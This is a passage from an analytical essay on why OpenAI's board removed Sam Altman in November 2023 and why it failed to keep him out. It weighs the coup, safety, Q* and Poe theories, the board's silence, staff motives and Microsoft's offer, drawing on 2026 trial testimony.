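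Altman's testimony in 2026 agrees with Brockman's description of the noon call, and no later evidence seems to have contradicted it. But Brockman described how the directors had acted, and said he was still trying to find out why. The only new detail reporters had that night was therefore about the board's conduct, and it made the board look abrupt and secretive. Altman wrote in his own post that he had loved his time at OpenAI and would "have more to say about what's next later". He did not respond to the charge against him, and the board had given him no specifics.

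OpenAI declined to explain the alleged lack of candour, so O'Brien's article cited industry analysts instead. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester guessed that the departure was about "issues with the individual in question", not the technology or the business. His explanation was less newsworthy than the theories that followed it, though WilmerHale reached much the same conclusion four months later.

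### The coup

Employees used the word "coup" when speaking to Sutskever at the all-hands meeting, and McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were using it in calls to staff, The Mendocino Voice reported. SiliconANGLE used it in a headline by the end of the weekend. Even Platformer, which thought the directors might have had a point, referred on Monday to Sutskever's "role in the coup".

People who called Altman's removal a coup in 2023 were wrong if they meant a seizure of power by people with no right to it, because the directors had the right to dismiss a chief executive, as WilmerHale confirmed. But people also use "coup" for a removal that an insider with a grievance has planned in secret, and later evidence gave that version some support. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and by his own account Sutskever had been considering the removal for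 at least a year.

One reader of Marcus's newsletter reversed the accusation, writing that the week looked "like a coup of the board by Altman". Few others described it that way at the time. By the trial in 2026, the usual name for the episode was "the blip", which Lopatto said she was "very, very sick of" hearing. The name suits Altman's side because it implies a brief interruption before things return to normal.

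### Safety, effective altruism and Q*

The theory that the directors had acted to slow down dangerous technology came partly from Sutskever, one of the directors, whose appeal to the mission at the all-hands meeting led some employees to believe it. The same weekend, Swisher's unnamed sources were describing a split between the profit-minded and the nonprofit-minded. Lightcap denied on Saturday that safety was the reason, and Shear also denied it after the board appointed him.

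On Monday Platformer set out the circumstantial case anyway. Altman had announced GPTs eleven days before his removal. These custom chatbots were a step towards software that acts on its own, and their release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Altman was also trying to raise billions of dollars for a company to make AI chips, which might speed up the technology OpenAI had promised to develop cautiously.

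WilmerHale's findings and Toner's testimony weakened the theory that the board removed Altman over safety, but did not rule it out. Several of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews, so people who guessed "safety" in November 2023 were right about the subject of some of the disputes. But the complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board about those reviews.

A related theory was that effective altruism had motivated the removal. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and has long worried about advanced AI, and Toner and McCauley had both worked in it. It had a poor reputation that autumn because a jury had just convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and one of its best-known followers, of fraud. The theory could explain at most two of the four votes, and none of the six incidents was about anyone's philosophy.

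It better explains what the directors were prepared to risk. Toner testified that during the crisis they discussed merging with Anthropic and making its head, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI. Lopatto reported that Toner thought the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Most employees would have seen a merger with a rival as a defeat, but a director who cared mainly about how the world handled AI, and less about which company developed it, might not have. But this concerns how the directors behaved after the vote, and does little to explain why they distrusted Altman before it.

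The most dramatic story came last, on Wednesday 22 November, when Altman was already back. Reuters reported that researchers had sent the directors a letter before the vote, warning of a powerful discovery. The project, called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), had reportedly solved mathematics problems at the level of a primary-school pupil. A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. Axios's source had said the day before that no sudden technical leap had led to the dismissal, and WilmerHale later ruled out the pace of development as a reason.

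Q* was a real project, but the theory that it led to Altman's dismissal has come closer to being disproved than any other explanation. The theory also appeared too late to have influenced the staff or the settlement. It mainly shows how ready people still were to believe something extraordinary five days after the board had given its reason.

### D'Angelo's business and the dull theory

A popular explanation on X was that Adam D'Angelo had been protecting his own company, Quora. OpenAI's new GPTs competed with Quora's Poe, a service for building and using chatbots. Marcus lists this explanation among the theories that spread fastest.

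The Poe theory now looks weak. D'Angelo was the one director who kept his seat, and Marcus notes that Altman publicly rejected the theory once the crisis was over. Altman had the strongest motive to believe it. The theory also doesn't explain the other three votes. Altman had privately raised a similar objection to D'Angelo in April 2023, but there is no sign that he or anyone working for him started the version on X, and any outsider could easily have spotted the conflict of interest.

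The explanation that has held up best is the one the board gave in its announcement, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Marcus recalls that most people dismissed this as "a really dopey" theory because there was so little to support it. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, posted on X that Altman had lied to him, but Marcus at first took this for hearsay. Early in December, when Altman had been back at work for more than a week, an article by Charles Duhigg in The New Yorker gave what Marcus called the first direct insight into the board's thinking since the announcement, and it fitted the board's explanation exactly.

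### The effort at Altman's house

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Altman went home to San Francisco and gathered a group to plan his return. It included lawyers, former staff and two people who knew how to handle the press. One of them, Chris Lehane, a communications consultant who later joined OpenAI, encouraged Altman to be active on social media. The other, Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman insisted several times that every director who had voted against him should resign.

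By one account, Altman also told Murati, then interim chief executive, that his team was doing "opposition research" (looking for damaging facts) on her and the others responsible for his removal. Altman has said he does not remember telling her this. If he did, it would help to explain why she was so quiet on the Friday and Saturday, when the directors were counting on her to defend their decision. However, she is not known to have given it as a reason.

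The version Altman gave the jury in May 2026 involved much less planning than the magazine's. Lopatto reported that he described a "fog of war" in which he did not know what was going on. People were resigning, and he went to Brockman's house, wanting to find a way to stabilise the company. He was angry at the thought of having to "clean up a mess I didn't make". Both versions can be true, since Altman could have been bewildered even with a consultant present. But a jury that heard only his version would have pictured a rescue rather than the campaign that the magazine's readers would have seen.

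On Sunday Altman posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge at OpenAI's offices. Field recalls that hundreds of employees posted hearts to show they wanted him back, and that many repeated the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Platformer described Altman's posts as "cleverly coordinated" with his allies and wrote that they made him look like an elected leader about to return by popular demand. Some of this was surely spontaneous, since people who fear for their company and like their boss will say so without prompting.

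Altman also had help he had not organised. On Sunday 19 November, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Frank Shaw, who ran Microsoft's communications, about why the board had dismissed Altman, according to an exhibit published by Internal Tech Emails. Microsoft was thus working out its own explanation while Nadella was failing to get one from the directors. On Monday Nadella gave Swisher an interview to reassure customers because, he testified, the drama was "drowning out" what they cared about. After reviewing more than 200 court documents, GeekWire reported that they showed how Microsoft's senior leaders "rally in a crisis".

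The directors could not rely on OpenAI's press office, which worked for executives who wanted the decision reversed. Sutskever, their only spokesman, disliked publicity and changed sides on Monday. Toner declined to comment when Platformer emailed her that weekend.

The directors could have reached people if they had wanted to. They had published on OpenAI's website on Friday and could write to every employee, as they did on Sunday night. Less than two months earlier, a Platformer journalist had asked Toner on stage at a technology conference whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if she had to. Any reporter covering the story would have taken her call. But the directors had not agreed on what to say, and they had no one prepared to say it.

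Farrow, who had interviewed more than a hundred people, has given the most direct explanation of the board's silence. In Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, he said the directors "fell silent" because they followed legal advice not to explain the dismissal in full, and that some people now acknowledge the advice was bad. The former directors have said nothing as firm in public about their lawyers. Farrow also thought many of the directors were junior and unused to Silicon Valley politics. He did not say who now acknowledges that the advice was bad, so nobody else can check whether the lawyers told the directors to say nothing or only to be careful.

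### The effect on the coverage

People who say the board lost because it stayed silent may mean that the silence shaped what journalists wrote, that it made employees more hostile, or that Altman would have stayed out if the directors had explained themselves. These claims need different evidence, and the first could be true even if the last is false.

The evidence that silence shaped the coverage is strong. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the board had given "only vague reasons", and named Musk among those asking for better ones. Field remembers the "strikingly vague" post immediately setting off a "laundry list of conspiracy theories". Platformer noted that Lightcap and Shear kept ruling out explanations, including malfeasance and a dispute over safety, while nobody offered one. The combined effect, it wrote, was "to all but exonerate Altman".

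Later press opinion points the same way, since journalists became more sympathetic to the board's complaint as they learned what it was. By early December 2023, according to Fortune, Toner had acquired "a less-than-flattering rap online", and an interview in which she gave no examples did little to improve it. When she gave examples in May 2024, Fortune (2024) put one of them in its headline, although it still wrote of a "coup" and its "ringleaders". By April 2026, Semafor was running a headline about Altman's trustworthiness, and Farrow was calling the people who had tried to protect the nonprofit "noble-minded". The next month, Field could summarise the reason for the dismissal in a parenthesis, as an alleged pattern of lying or omission.

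Other things had changed besides the specific examples. Other people were criticising Altman in May 2024, and by 2026 OpenAI was a far more powerful company, which reporters had more reason to investigate. The board's reputation also recovered less than Altman's suffered. Headlines in May 2026 repeated Nadella's phrase "amateur city", and Lopatto saw nothing improper in Nadella's attempts to steady a partner that seemed to be collapsing. Much of the public reaction to the trial was amusement. Fortune reported that Murati's text telling Altman "this is very bad" became a widely shared joke online.

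An earlier explanation would therefore probably have made the coverage more critical of Altman, but not favorable to the directors. A researcher could test this by sorting each week's headlines by whether they mention anything Altman did. If such mentions became much more common after each disclosure, and especially after December 2023, when few other scandals were drawing attention, that would be good evidence that the lack of examples mattered.

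### The effect on the staff

The best evidence that silence hardened opposition inside OpenAI is that senior executives asked for an explanation and attached consequences to not getting one. According to Toner, Murati did not want the interim job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. According to Hagey, the executives later gave the directors half an hour to explain themselves or resign. At least in form, the directors could have met both demands by explaining their decision. Almost all employees then signed a letter repeating the complaint that the board had provided no written evidence.

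Murati eventually heard all the directors' reasons and still worked to get Altman back, so knowing the reasons was not enough to win her support. By "legitimize" she may have meant, for example, winning over her colleagues or following a process they could respect, rather than being told why. The letter's signatories also had grievances that no list of incidents would have answered, including that the directors had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

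Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety and signed the letter, testified under oath that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to an account of her testimony on the website SarkariForms, she understood Altman's return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She did not mention a lack of evidence against him. As a safety worker, she was the kind of employee the directors might have hoped to win over. She also had no obvious reason to flatter Altman, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. One person's recollection cannot represent 700 others, but it shows that someone could sign out of worry about OpenAI's mission, without any view on whether Altman had been candid.

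Employees hoping to sell shares also had a financial reason, not necessarily a cynical one, to want Altman back. The Information reported that his removal had put the tender offer for their shares at risk and, later, that the sale would go ahead now that he had returned. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the offer, was also lobbying for his return. No signatory is known to have given the sale as a reason for signing, though people seldom admit to such a motive. Marcus thought the sale was a good reason to discount what 750 employees had felt.

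Microsoft's job offer made threatening to leave much safer, though it did not make anyone prefer Altman. The staff's letter cited Microsoft's assurance that there were positions for all of them. Scott did not publicly promise to match their pay until Tuesday 21 November, after most of the staff had signed. So the early signatories knew they would have jobs, but may not have known what would happen to their shares.

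Employees also liked Altman, or at least credited him with the company's success. Platformer judged that ChatGPT had made the nonprofit "an afterthought" in the minds of OpenAI's staff. The hearts were public, so employees could see which colleagues had not posted one. The letter also listed its signers, starting with Murati, and anyone who didn't sign might soon be working for Altman. Toner has said that people at OpenAI feared retaliation from him. Signatures collected this way are weaker evidence of what employees believed than a secret ballot would have been.

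Nobody measured staff opinion before the weekend's other events. By the time the letter circulated, the board had replaced Murati with Shear, dozens of people had responded by announcing that they would leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI staff. The 95% who signed were responding to all of this as well as to three days without an explanation.

The board's silence probably hardened the executives' opposition and gave everyone else a respectable complaint, but it is unclear how many employees it swayed. OpenAI may still have evidence that would help answer this. If the times of the signatures survive, they would show whether support for the letter built steadily or jumped when Murati's and Sutskever's names appeared. Messages from the Saturday on the company's internal chat would be better evidence, because employees wrote them before Microsoft had offered them anything.

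### Whether speaking would have kept Altman out

The weakest claim is that the board's silence decided the outcome. Platformer criticized the silence but wrote on the Monday after the firing that the directors were "never going to win a fight" with Altman, even if they had communicated their position effectively. Altman later said something similar in a podcast interview that Musk's side raised at the trial. According to California Insider, he said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that "its own kind of governance failure".

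Microsoft's behaviour is the main reason to doubt that others' accounts of the removal decided the outcome. California Insider reported that internal documents shown in court indicate Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman and his colleagues by Saturday 18 November, the day after the announcement. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft. According to Courthouse News, Nadella told the jury that he wanted to keep the group and had worried that they would start their own company or go to Google or Musk's xAI.

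Those reasons would have applied however well the directors explained themselves, unless the explanation had made Nadella unwilling to employ Altman at all. Nadella agreed at the trial that a lack of candour is grounds for dismissing a chief executive, but at Microsoft Altman would have had a different job, running a research group under him. The examples the directors could most safely have published, the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, would probably not have stopped Nadella from hiring Altman.

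This offer made Altman much stronger in the negotiations because he could refuse terms and still have a job for himself and his whole team, whatever the public thought of the charges. On the Sunday night he told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration" for his return. He and Nadella had replied that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

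Specific charges would also have brought specific denials. Altman has since responded to several of them, such as with the tax reasons he gave for holding the startup fund. In November 2023, Lehane and a group of lawyers could have helped him do so within hours. The directors would have had to reply just as quickly, with no one to speak for them.

Most of the board's main complaints were public by the spring of 2025, and witnesses repeated them under oath in May 2026, but Altman was still chief executive. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he would ever fire himself, he said he had "no current plans to do so". If the examples had been strong enough to keep him out in 2023, one might expect them to have caused him more trouble afterwards. This is a rough test, and it is biased in his favour, because by then he was back in office under a board that had declared its confidence in him, and removing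 a chief executive is harder than declining to reinstate one.

Mowshowitz's opposing view, that the lack of a real explanation doomed the dismissal, still has some merit. Nobody could vote the directors out, so Altman returned only because they agreed to it. Rather than convince 770 people, they had to keep enough of the staff, and enough of the executives' goodwill, to believe that OpenAI would survive if they held on. If Murati had described at the Friday meeting what she had told the board, some of the other executives might have hesitated, and Nadella would have been dealing with a divided company. But that would have depended more on her than on anything the directors wrote.

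An explanation on Friday would at least have reached employees and executives before they committed themselves in public. On Saturday reporters were already hearing that the directors were wavering, and Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". By Monday, after the letter, an explanation would have come too late to change much.

No document can prove what would have happened if the board had explained itself, but some could narrow the possibilities. The messages between Nadella and his lawyers on the Saturday might show whether Microsoft was waiting to hear the board's reasons or had already decided to back Altman, though Microsoft could withhold many of them as privileged. The executives who gave the directors 30 minutes could be more helpful, if asked under oath what explanation they would have accepted and whether any answer would have stopped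 them from signing.
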